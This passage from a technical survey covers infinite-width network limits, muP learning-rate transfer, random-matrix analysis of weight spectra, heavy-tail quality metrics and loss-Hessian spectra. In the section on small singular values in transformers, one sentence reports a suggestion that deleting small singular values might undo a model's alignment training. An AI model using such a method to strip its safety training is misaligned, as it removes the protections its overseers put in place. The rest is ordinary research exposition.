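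Chizat and Bach proved that if the infinite network's distribution converges, it converges to one with the lowest possible loss, provided that the initial units cover enough directions. Their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence or give a width at which a finite network would behave the same way.

### Why this limit is less universal

In the kernel limit, only the variance of the initial output weights matters, but when features change, other properties of their distribution matter too. In the one-step example, the output rises to 0.94 when the output weights start at ±1, but to 0.91 when they start as normal variables with the same variance. The two networks are equally wide and start with the same kernel.

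The data and the architecture also matter more. A theorist can compute the NTK before seeing any labels, but the distribution ρ changes in response to the labels, so a different task produces different hidden units. A fixed kernel can no longer summarize the architecture, so the theorist has to track the hidden layers themselves. For deep networks, dynamical mean-field theory gives equations for how averages over these layers evolve, but the equations rarely have simple solutions.

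The initial scale of the output can also determine whether features change noticeably at a given width. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and co-authors in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match one with three hidden units. The larger network's units grew and turned toward the three target directions when its output was multiplied by 0.1, but hardly moved when it was multiplied by 30, although the loss still fell.

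### Two possible limits

In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved that, among scalings that are powers of the width n, every one that is stable (nothing diverges) and nontrivial (the output changes during training) leads either to a kernel limit or to a feature-learning limit. A factor between 1/√n and 1/n therefore does not give an intermediate limit in which features change only a little.

The one-hidden-layer network shows why. Divide its output by nᵃ and keep the initial weights of order 1. The output moves by order 1 in a step if the learning rate is proportional to n^(2a−1). Each hidden unit then moves by about n^(a−1). The outcome depends on a:

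- Below 1/2, the initial output grows without bound as the network widens.
- From 1/2 up to but not including 1, the hidden units change by an amount that shrinks to zero. This is the kernel regime.
- At exactly 1, the hidden units change by order 1, so the network learns features.
- Above 1, the output can change only if the hidden units grow without bound.

When a = 3/4, each unit still moves by about 0.1 at a width of 10,000, but by 0.01 at a width of 100 million. The boundary is therefore sharp only in the infinite-width limit, and a finite network can lie anywhere between the two regimes. The theorem also uses a weak definition of feature learning, which requires the hidden units to change but not to become more useful.

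### The muP rules

The maximal update parameterization extends the a = 1 scaling to deep networks. Its rules for a network with d inputs, hidden layers of width n and one output are as follows, where η is a constant that engineers tune:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/d | ηn | η |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | 1/n | η | η/n |
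| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

Adam is a common optimizer that rescales gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate. In a network of width n, a unit in a later hidden layer adds up n changes that push in the same direction, so each weight should move by about 1/n. With muP, the Adam rate for these layers is therefore η/n, where the tuned constant η stays the same as the width grows. If the best rate at width 256 is 0.004, the muP rate at width 4,096 is 0.00025.

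Yang, Hu and co-authors tested this idea on transformers soon afterward. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew wider, but under muP it hardly changed. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and reused its settings on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for its size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as training the large model.

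Developers have since adopted the method widely. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list several openly documented language models that use variants of muP. They also note that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it used muP, and that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP.

### When learning rates transfer

The early experiments did not explain why the best learning rate converges as networks widen. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that it does in deep linear networks, which have no activation function. Only the L matrices between hidden layers are trained. With learning rate η and one training example whose squared entries average 1 and whose target is y, the first step makes each trained matrix contribute about ηy to the output, for a total of ηLy. This total equals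 the target when η = 1/L, so the best learning rate converges to 1/L. The remaining terms involve higher powers of η and vanish as the network widens, so the best rate at width n differs from its limit by at most about 1/√n.

Under the standard initial variance of 1/n for the output weights, the same step changes the output about n times as much, and the best learning rate falls toward zero. Hayou also proved learning-rate transfer under muP after any fixed number of steps, provided the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. Transfer also held in experiments that the theorem does not cover, using ReLU networks of depth 3, 9 and 27 trained with Adam.

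A best learning rate that converges slowly as width grows is still of little use. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compared two errors. Let b be the distance between the best learning rate at width n and its infinite-width value. The loss is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so using the width-n rate on a very wide network raises the loss by about b², up to a constant factor. Let a be the difference between the best losses at width n and at infinite width. They call transfer fast if b² shrinks faster than a, and proved that tuning on a small network eventually works better than using the same computation to tune the large one directly exactly when transfer is fast.

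Some tasks do not meet this condition, even under muP. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, which requires very many units. The best learning rate kept drifting as width increased, and b² shrank no faster than a. In another synthetic task, the best rate found at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

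The learning rate transferred much better in a small Llama-style transformer. The rate tuned at width 128 was essentially the best one at width 2,048, even though the loss was still improving with width. To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues split each step's reduction in loss among different directions in each weight matrix. The 60 strongest directions accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The other directions improved with width but depended little on the learning rate. When they replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over directions, the pattern weakened and transfer became less accurate. This evidence comes from experiments and is mostly qualitative.

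In small image networks, the part that stayed the same across widths corresponded to easy examples, and the part that varied corresponded to hard ones. Two networks of different widths can therefore share a best learning rate and still differ on hard examples.

The proofs described so far hold the number of training steps fixed, but developers usually train larger models for longer. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) let the number of steps grow with the width n of a linear network with one trainable matrix. They proved fast transfer when the number of steps grows more slowly than √n. At a width of 10,000, √n is 100, far fewer steps than it takes to train a large language model. They proved only that this condition is sufficient, so transfer may well hold in longer runs.

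Sakai and Imaizumi also found a case in which fast transfer fails although the best learning rate converges at the usual speed. The inputs are perpendicular and equally long, so a single learning rate lets the infinite network fit every example at once. After T steps, the loss gap and the extra loss from transfer both shrink as n^(−T). Transfer therefore fails more by definition than in practice, since both are negligible after a few steps at a width of 10,000.

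### What happens in language models

Measurements in language models pose the most serious challenge to the usual explanation of transfer. The rules are based on the assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than its random initial weights do, and that the ratio between the two alignments grows as the square root of the width. A network 16 times wider would then need relative updates (the change in the weights divided by their size) 4 times smaller to change its hidden layers equally fast. Kosson and colleagues measured this ratio in Llama-style models and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of the same size.

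Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction proportional to ηλ, the product of the learning rate η and a coefficient λ. Over time, it brings the relative size of updates to a level proportional to √(ηλ). Lowering η for a wider network without changing λ gives the smaller relative updates that muP prescribes, but in experiments by Kosson and colleagues, the learning rate then transferred poorly across widths. When they raised λ to keep ηλ constant, relative updates were equal at all widths and the learning rate transferred well. They conclude that muP acts mainly as a learning-rate warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and they could largely replace it with a stronger explicit warmup.

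They attribute the assumption's failure to large batches. With one example per step, the update is a multiple of that example's input, so the two align perfectly. Real batches often contain more tokens than a layer has units, whereas the infinite-width limit assumes fewer tokens than units. Successful transfer in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the muP limit for most of its training.

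### Agreement between networks of different widths

A direct test is to train networks of several widths and compare them. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, did this under muP with image networks and transformers. The width needed for close agreement depended on the task:

| Data | Training | Width for near agreement |
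|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, about 5 million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet photographs | Four passes, with altered copies | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text | One pass | About 4,000 |

Besides having similar loss curves, networks gave increasingly similar scores to the correct answer on individual test images and missing words as width grew. The similarities between the hidden-layer representations of different inputs also converged, as did the transformers' attention patterns. This is closer to universality of features and behavior than most results about wide networks, although the overall measure of agreement was still an average over a test set.

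On ImageNet and text, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Wider networks matched each other for longer. Part of the gap comes from random variation in the initial weights, which averaging the outputs of several networks removes. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so most of the gap is systematic. In the image networks, Vyas and colleagues linked the gap to the NTK at the end of training. Its eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the task lay along directions that the network learns slowly.

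Training repeatedly on the same data further weakened the agreement between networks of different widths. After many passes through 200,000 images, training losses still differed between the widest networks, although test performance converged. When half the labels in a smaller set were wrong, networks of different widths also differed clearly on test images.

Vyas and colleagues found that late in training, the gap in loss between a network of width n and the infinite-width limit shrank as a power of n that differed between ImageNet and text and was far from 1/n. If finite width were a small correction to the limit, the gap should shrink as 1/n on every task. These networks seem to approach a limit, but at a rate that depends on the task.

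### Very deep networks

Depth also requires a choice of scale. Each layer of a residual network adds a term to a running total, which stays bounded as the number of layers L grows only if the terms shrink. Theorists usually multiply each term by 1/√L or 1/L.

At initialization, the layers' additions are random and partly cancel. With a factor of 1/√L, they add up to order 1, so the total follows a random walk from layer to layer. With 1/L, they nearly disappear, and the total changes smoothly. During training, the layers push the output in the same direction, so each needs to contribute only about 1/L. Under the 1/√L factor, this requires each layer's output before scaling to change by only about 1/√L, or 0.1 in a network of 100 layers. This change vanishes as depth grows, much as hidden units freeze in the kernel regime. Under the 1/L factor, each layer's output before scaling changes by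 order 1. Simon and colleagues cite work by Dey and co-authors showing that the two scalings lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

When width n and depth L both grow, the result may depend on which grows faster. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proved that the order does not matter for linear residual networks with a factor of 1/√L, provided that training clips each update to a maximum size. The error after a fixed number of steps is at most a constant times (1/√n + 1/√L). Without clipping, the output still converges for typical initial weights, but rare ones produce such large outputs that the average squared output becomes infinite as depth grows. Zhang and Hayou report that earlier work established a similar result during training for the 1/L factor.

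In networks without residual connections, the order in which width and depth go to infinity matters even before training, because the random errors described earlier depend on the ratio of depth to width. In a linear network, taking width to infinity first preserves the length of an input's hidden vector, but taking depth to infinity first shrinks its typical length to zero.

Depth has a larger effect when there are many inputs. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, studied the matrix of similarities between the hidden vectors of m inputs in such a network. Its limiting spectrum depends on depth times m divided by width, so the infinite-width limit may be accurate for one input but inaccurate for several hundred at the same width. For 200 perpendicular inputs of equal size, every eigenvalue is 1 in the infinite-width limit,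 but their formula gives eigenvalues from about 0.50 to 1.80 for a network with five layers of width 10,000.

### Finite networks as approximations

Many theorists treat real networks as approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. It implies that finite size usually makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory or computation. They say that a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not obtain in any other way would refute the hypothesis.

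The best support for the hypothesis is the agreement across widths and the advantage of wide networks when data do not repeat. But Vyas and colleagues found that when half the labels were wrong, some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones. This probably does not refute the hypothesis, since the narrow networks may have memorized fewer wrong labels, and stopping training early might have the same effect.

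A harder problem is to say which infinite network a real one approximates. The experiments on width held training time fixed, but developers increase data and training along with model size. An infinitely wide network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so this limit can't explain how loss depends on model size. Simon and colleagues therefore expect to need limits in which several quantities grow together at fixed ratios, such as the ratio of data to parameters. The large batches used to train language models suggest also fixing the ratio of batch size to width. Allowing more ratios makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, because a theorist can answer a failed prediction by choosing a different limit. A fair test would choose the ratios using small networks and then predict the behavior of a larger one.

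## Eigenvalues of weight matrices

Before training, the eigenvalues of a large weight matrix follow a curve that depends only on the matrix's shape and the variance of its entries. Mathematicians have proved this for random matrices, and researchers compare trained matrices with this curve. Departures from it are often a sign of something the network has learned, but a network can also learn a lot while its eigenvalues still follow the curve. The strongest claim in this area is that the shape of the eigenvalue distribution shows how good a model is, but it relies on correlations that fail for some kinds of network.

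### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Most weight matrices are not symmetric, and many are not square, so researchers study their singular values. A matrix W maps the unit sphere of inputs to an ellipsoid, and the singular values of W are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The singular vectors are the input directions that W stretches by those amounts and the output directions to which it maps them. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW.

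Let W have n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and let q = m/n. The entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n, which amounts to using entries of variance 1 and dividing WᵀW by n. As both dimensions grow with q fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of WᵀW approaches the density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqλ), with λ± = (1 ± √q)².

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, proved in 1967. The density is zero outside the two edges. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns has q = 1/4, so its eigenvalues lie between about 0.25 and 2.25 and its singular values between 0.5 and 1.5. For a square matrix, the singular values run from 0 to 2.

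The distribution of the entries drops out for much the same reason as in the central limit theorem. Take the average squared eigenvalue, which is a sum of products of four entries. A product averages to zero unless every entry in it appears at least twice. Most of the products that remain pair two different entries, so their average depends only on the variance. The few others are fourth powers of a single entry. The total is

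(n − 1)/n + (m − 1)/n + μ₄/n,

where μ₄ is the average fourth power of an entry after rescaling to variance 1. It is 1 for entries of ±1 and 3 for normal entries, so at n = 4,000 the two totals differ by only 0.0005. Both approach 1 + q. The averages of higher powers work in the same way, and together they determine the curve.

The law fails for entries with infinite variance. In *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, Guionnet and Piccolo (2025) note that symmetric matrices with such entries have unbounded limiting spectra. They also prove that, for weights with infinite variance, the spectrum of the matrix of similarities between a random network's hidden units depends on the weight distribution.

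### Gaps between neighboring eigenvalues

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the whole histogram. Local statistics describe the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues, rescaled so that the average gap is 1. In a large random matrix with real entries, a gap of size s has approximately the density

p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

About 0.8 percent of the gaps are below 0.1, compared with 9.5 percent for points scattered independently. A symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) shows why small gaps are rare. Its two eigenvalues differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is close to zero only if a − c and b are both close to zero.

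This gap law is more universal than the histogram. It holds both for WᵀW and for symmetric random matrices, whose histogram is instead a semicircle. Guionnet and Piccolo report that it holds in some regimes even when the entries have infinite variance.

Because the gap law holds so widely, it is also a poor way to detect learning. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, measured the gaps in trained image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and could not statistically distinguish any network's gaps from the random-matrix law. The gaps followed the law whether or not training had changed a network's weights much.

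### Learned patterns inside and outside the bulk

Suppose training adds one pattern to a square random matrix W whose entries have variance 1/n. The result is W + θuvᵀ, where u and v are directions of length 1 and θ is the pattern's strength. The added term takes the part of an input that lies along v and sends it to u. Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi proved in 2012 how the largest singular value behaves as n grows:

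- If θ is at most 1, it stays at 2, the edge of the bulk.
- If θ is greater than 1, it moves to θ + 1/θ.

A pattern of strength θ = 2 produces a singular value of 2.5, well outside the bulk. The squared cosine of the angle between the corresponding singular vector and the true direction is 1 − 1/θ², or 0.75, so the singular vector also captures most of the pattern. At strength 0.9, the spectrum looks the same as it would with no pattern.

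A hidden pattern can still strongly affect a layer's output. If n is 10,000 and the input is v, the random part of the matrix contributes about 0.01 to the output along u, while a pattern of strength 0.9 contributes 0.9, so a later layer that reads the direction u receives almost no noise.

Covariance matrices have a similar threshold. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as 1 + √q times the noise variance, or 1.5 times the variance when q = 1/4. The paper treats outliers as structure and the bulk as noise, but the theorem supports only the first claim, because weak patterns remain in the bulk.

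### Random-looking weights in image networks

Thamm and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values in the second hidden layer still fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve, although the researchers had to adjust the curve's upper edge. A few lay above that edge. The entries of a random singular vector are normally distributed, and only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values clearly departed from this. Large pretrained networks gave similar results, which suggests that trained weights consist of the random initial weights plus a few strong learned patterns.

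A second experiment shows that a layer's spectrum can look random even when the layer has learned something useful. The same network was trained in the kernel regime, where weights barely move, and classified 50.4 percent of test images correctly, compared with 55.2 percent for the ordinary network. The spectrum and singular vectors of its second hidden layer still looked random, yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3 percent. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones revealed a few strong directions, but this requires a copy of the initial weights.

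In an extreme case, a network learns to imitate another network with random weights. The learned weights would pass every test of randomness even if the copy were perfect.

### Small singular values in transformers

In language models, the smallest singular values also carry information. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Many of the matrices in these models are far from square. One type in BERT has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so q is 1/4 and the initial singular values have a lower edge well above zero. Training can push singular values below that edge as well as above the upper one. Staats and colleagues found outliers at both ends whose singular vectors lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs.

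They then sorted the singular values of each Pythia weight matrix by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth made predictions substantially worse for every matrix type. In the matrices with small outliers, removing the smallest tenth worsened predictions more than removing groups from the middle.

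They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterward sharply reduced it. They suggest that deleting small singular values could also undo a model's alignment training, though they did not test this.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, ran larger removals on attention matrices and measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent:

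| Model | Singular values removed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All above the estimated edge | 63% | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | As many as lie above the edge, chosen at random from below it | 46% | 33% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | About a fifth of those in one matrix type, all from below the edge | 66% | 25% |

The LLaMA-3 result alone shows that some singular values below the edge are not noise. The location of the edge is also doubtful. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in a query matrix count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square random matrix, this estimate is only about a third of the true variance, so the standard edge formula would label about 31 percent of the singular values as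 outliers.

The comparison also matched the number of singular values removed but not their size. In Mistral's query matrices, the outliers accounted for 88 percent of the sum of squared singular values, so removing them erased most of the matrix. The experiments confirm that large singular values matter, but they do not show that a Marchenko–Pastur edge separates signal from noise.

### Heavy tails as a measure of quality

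Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that modern networks depart from the Marchenko–Pastur picture more radically. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they reported spectra with heavy tails instead of a bulk with a sharp edge. In the tail, the density of eigenvalues falls roughly as

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one in ten of the tail's eigenvalues is more than ten times the value where the tail begins, compared with one in a thousand if α is 4.

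The program's main practical claim is that α predicts, without test data, how well a network handles new data. An engineer fits α for each layer and averages the results. A variant called α̂ weights each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), layers with α between 2 and about 5 or 6 typically generalize better, and values below 2 indicate overfitting. In its experiments on small networks, α dropped toward 2 as performance on new data improved, and fell below 2 before that performance collapsed.

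The universality claim is that the eigenvalue spectra of weight matrices have the same form, and the same best exponent of 2, across networks with different architectures, data and training. The evidence is empirical, and several groups have tried to derive the pattern.

### Attempts to explain the tails

Random matrices with heavy-tailed entries have heavy-tailed spectra, but Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, point out that the individual entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed. They propose that eigenvalues repel each other less in structured matrices. A diagonal matrix is the extreme case, since its eigenvalues are simply its entries and can take any values independently. In their model, the probability of a set of N eigenvalues contains a factor

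|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

for every pair. When κ is very large, this gives the Marchenko–Pastur law. When κ is finite, the tail has no upper edge, and it becomes heavier as κ shrinks. For weight matrices, the result is a power law that an exponential factor eventually cuts off. They derived it from an assumption about the distribution of trained features, without analyzing gradient descent itself.

The model may describe only the histogram of the eigenvalues, not the spacing between them. Its repulsion exponent is κ/N, compared with 1 for an ordinary random matrix with real entries. With κ = 2 and N = 4,096 eigenvalues, κ/N is about 0.0005, so neighboring eigenvalues would hardly repel. But Thamm and colleagues found that eigenvalues in trained networks repel as strongly as those of an ordinary random matrix.

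In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) used statistical mechanics to derive formulas for a layer's quality. They associate the exponent α = 2 with ideal learning and tested their assumptions on a three-layer network. They also derived a second condition for an ideal layer, related to the renormalization group, and found that it agrees well with α in large pretrained models. The formulas take a trained layer's spectrum as input, so they can't predict which exponent a given architecture and dataset will produce.

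In simpler networks, theorists can work out what causes the tail. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, along with an even simpler linear type. They assumed that the strengths of the patterns in the target follow a power law, derived the spectrum of the trained weights, and linked parts of it to underfitting and overfitting. Their equations extend beyond the range that theorems cover, but simulations agree closely with them.

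In these networks the tail comes from the task, so its exponent can vary with the task. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that data cannot fully explain the exponent, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. This supports a role for architecture, but it also counts against a universal exponent.

The most recent account is statistical. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start with the marginal likelihood, which measures how well a network's features explain the training data, averaged over possible weights in the final layer. If the final layer fits the training data exactly, they can compute this quantity from its weights alone. With the best choice of one regularization constant, its negative logarithm is, up to terms that do not matter for comparisons,

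F = ½ log(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. A lower F should mean a better model. Across a large collection of image networks, the rank correlation between F and test accuracy was −0.71. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models in random order, correlations at least this negative would occur about 9 and 5 percent of the time. F did not predict accuracy for vision transformers, or for networks that randomly switched off units before the final layer during training.

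The formula doesn't obviously favor heavy tails. F is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal. For example, it is 0 for the pair 1 and 1, and about 0.42 for 0.1 and 1.9. Wilson and colleagues prove that F falls as a "heaviness" parameter rises, when the ratio of that parameter to the rate of the exponential cutoff is optimal. But keeping the ratio optimal also requires a stronger cutoff, which makes the tail lighter relative to the average eigenvalue. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to think that a spectrum might predict quality than to think that heavy tails in particular do.

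F also tracked test error during training, with correlations above 0.92. For these comparisons, Wilson and colleagues set the regularization constant using the point in training where test error was lowest. They acknowledge that engineers cannot yet use the method to decide when to stop training.

### Objections to the heavy-tail program

Thamm and colleagues questioned whether the tails follow power laws. A true power law has the same slope throughout its tail on logarithmic axes. In most of their networks the slope varied along the tail, and statistical tests rejected a power law in six of eight cases. Supporters of the program largely accept this difficulty. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) acknowledges that other distributions can also look straight on logarithmic axes, and that a power law with an exponential cutoff often fits better.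 If the tail does not follow a power law, a fitted α can still be a useful summary of the spectrum's shape, but it is not a critical exponent in the physicist's sense.

The shape of the matrix also affects the fit. Even before any learning, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix is about 9 times the smallest when q is 1/4, and many more times the smallest when q is close to 1. Hu, Goel and colleagues found in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) that this difference biases comparisons between layers. They corrected for it by sampling smaller matrices of one fixed shape from every layer, which improved several uses of the method, such as deciding how much to prune each layer of a language model.

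In the 2018 experiments, changing only the batch size could turn a spectrum with a bulk and a few outliers into a heavy-tailed one. The tail exponent may therefore partly reflect the training hyperparameters, and it would predict a network's quality only as long as the same hyperparameters affected both the exponent and quality.

The correlation can also reverse when researchers pool different models. For example, a smaller α may go with higher accuracy among networks of the same depth, while deeper networks have both a larger α and higher accuracy. In the pooled data, a smaller α then appears to go with lower accuracy. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) found this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, in a public collection of models built to test such predictors. Measures of the tail's shape, such as α, predicted accuracy well among networks of equal depth but could do so poorly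 across depths, while measures of scale, such as the largest eigenvalue, showed the opposite pattern.

Supporters reply that α is meant for comparing similar models, and that α̂ combines shape with scale. This makes the claim easier to defend but much less universal. If one family of models has an average α of 3 and another has 4, these averages alone do not show which family is better.

### Jacobians of whole networks

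Random-matrix universality also applies to several layers acting together. The input–output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a late layer with respect to an early one, and it shows how small changes spread through the network. For a ReLU network it is a product

J = W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ W₁ D₀,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every active unit and 0 for every inactive one. About half the units are active at initialization. If the weights have variance σ²/n, each layer therefore multiplies the average squared singular value by σ²/2. With σ² = 2, the critical initialization, the average stays at 1. With σ² = 2.2, it grows to about 117 after 50 layers.

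*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest singular value of J is universal at fixed depth as width grows. The proof replaces the weights with normally distributed ones a layer at a time, much as in the exchange proof for wide networks. The result covers independent weights of variance 2/n whose largest entries shrink fast enough, so it includes randomly pruned networks once the remaining weights are rescaled. It assumes that an independent coin flip determines whether each unit is active.

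The theorem also allows normally distributed weights with weak correlations, but at a width of 10,000 the correlations would probably have to be far below one millionth. Trained weights are unlikely to meet this condition, so the theorem applies mainly to networks before training. It also covers only the largest singular value. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli derived in 2018 that, in very deep networks with suitably chosen weights, the whole spectrum approaches one of a few limiting shapes, depending on the activation function.

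### What singular values leave out

Two matrices can have the same singular values and compute different functions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first entry of its input, while the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) triples the second. Both leave the other entry unchanged, and both have singular values 3 and 1. If the first entry indicates a cat and the second a car, one layer amplifies the cat signal and the other amplifies the car signal. More generally, any rotation of a matrix's inputs or outputs leaves every singular value unchanged.

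Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, point out that a histogram of eigenvalues contains no information about eigenvectors, while a model's error depends on both. They recommend mathematical tools that track the two together.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the information missing from the spectrum matters in practice. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) proposes that language models lose general ability during fine-tuning mainly because their important singular vectors rotate, while the singular values stay about the same. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that restoring the singular values to what they were before fine-tuning hardly changed performance, either on tasks like those in the training data or on different ones. Fine-tuning had changed these values by at most about 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated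 among the largest or smallest. Comparing only the spectra before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss a substantial change in the model's behavior.

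## Eigenvalues of the loss Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Across many architectures, most of the eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are far larger. An image classifier usually has about one large eigenvalue per class, so the large ones reflect the labels. These findings come mostly from measurements, though mathematicians have proved parts of them for linear networks.

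### A network with two weights

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v. When the input and target are both 1, half the squared error is L = ½(vw − 1)². With the weights ordered (v, w), the Hessian has rows (w², 2vw − 1) and (2vw − 1, v²).

When both weights are 1, the loss is zero and both rows of the Hessian are (1, 1). The eigenvalues are 2 for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). Raising both weights changes their product, so the loss rises. Raising one by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 changes the product by only 0.0001, so the loss is almost flat in that direction.

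The Hessian is the sum of two parts. If f is the output and y the target, then

H = ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, which depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight. The second is the residual part, which is proportional to the error. When both weights are 0.5, the error is −0.75. Along the direction (1, 1), the Gauss–Newton part contributes 0.5 and the residual part −0.75, so the total is −0.25 and the loss curves downward.

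With several outputs f_c and many examples, the formula becomes

H = E[JᵀAJ] + E[Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c)∇²f_c],

where E averages over the examples, ℓ is the loss on one example, J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and A holds the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, the Gauss–Newton part has no negative eigenvalues, so any downward curvature comes from the residual part.

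The loss function affects which part dominates late in training. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) point out in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* that with squared error, the residual part vanishes as the network fits its data. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, the residual part then has a factor of 1 − p and the Gauss–Newton part a factor of p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 these factors are 0.01 and 0.0099, so both parts shrink together and either could end up larger. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) tracked both parts in VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The Gauss–Newton part grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, and later became negligible compared with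 the residual part.

### Estimating the spectrum of a very large matrix

The Hessian of VGG11 has about 784 trillion entries, which would fill more than 3,000 terabytes. Researchers never build it. They only multiply it by chosen vectors, using the fact that Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights θ move in the direction v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)]/ε for a small ε.

Standard software computes this product exactly, at a cost of a few ordinary gradient calculations. The Lanczos method then turns a series of such products into an estimate of the spectrum:

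1. Draw a random direction of length 1 and multiply it by H.
2. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along the current and previous directions, and rescale what remains to length 1. This is the next direction.
3. Repeat M times, recording the lengths and overlaps in a small M × M matrix.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the small matrix and draw a narrow bump at each one. The height of a bump is proportional to the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector.

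Averaging over several random starts improves the estimate. Papyan used 128 steps for most spectra. *WinQ* (2026) applies the same method to language models, with a loss computed on 200,000 tokens. The method estimates isolated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum much more accurately than those in the crowded middle, so its outliers are more reliable than the fine shape of its bulk.

### The bulk and the outliers

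Levent Sagun and co-authors described the pattern in 2016 and 2017 in networks with a few thousand weights, including one with 70 hidden units trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most eigenvalues formed a bulk near zero, and the number of outliers often equaled the number of classes. Behrooz Ghorbani and co-authors later tracked the spectrum of larger image networks during training. Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11 and ResNet18, which has residual connections, on four image datasets. Negative eigenvalues sometimes remained after hundreds of passes through the data.

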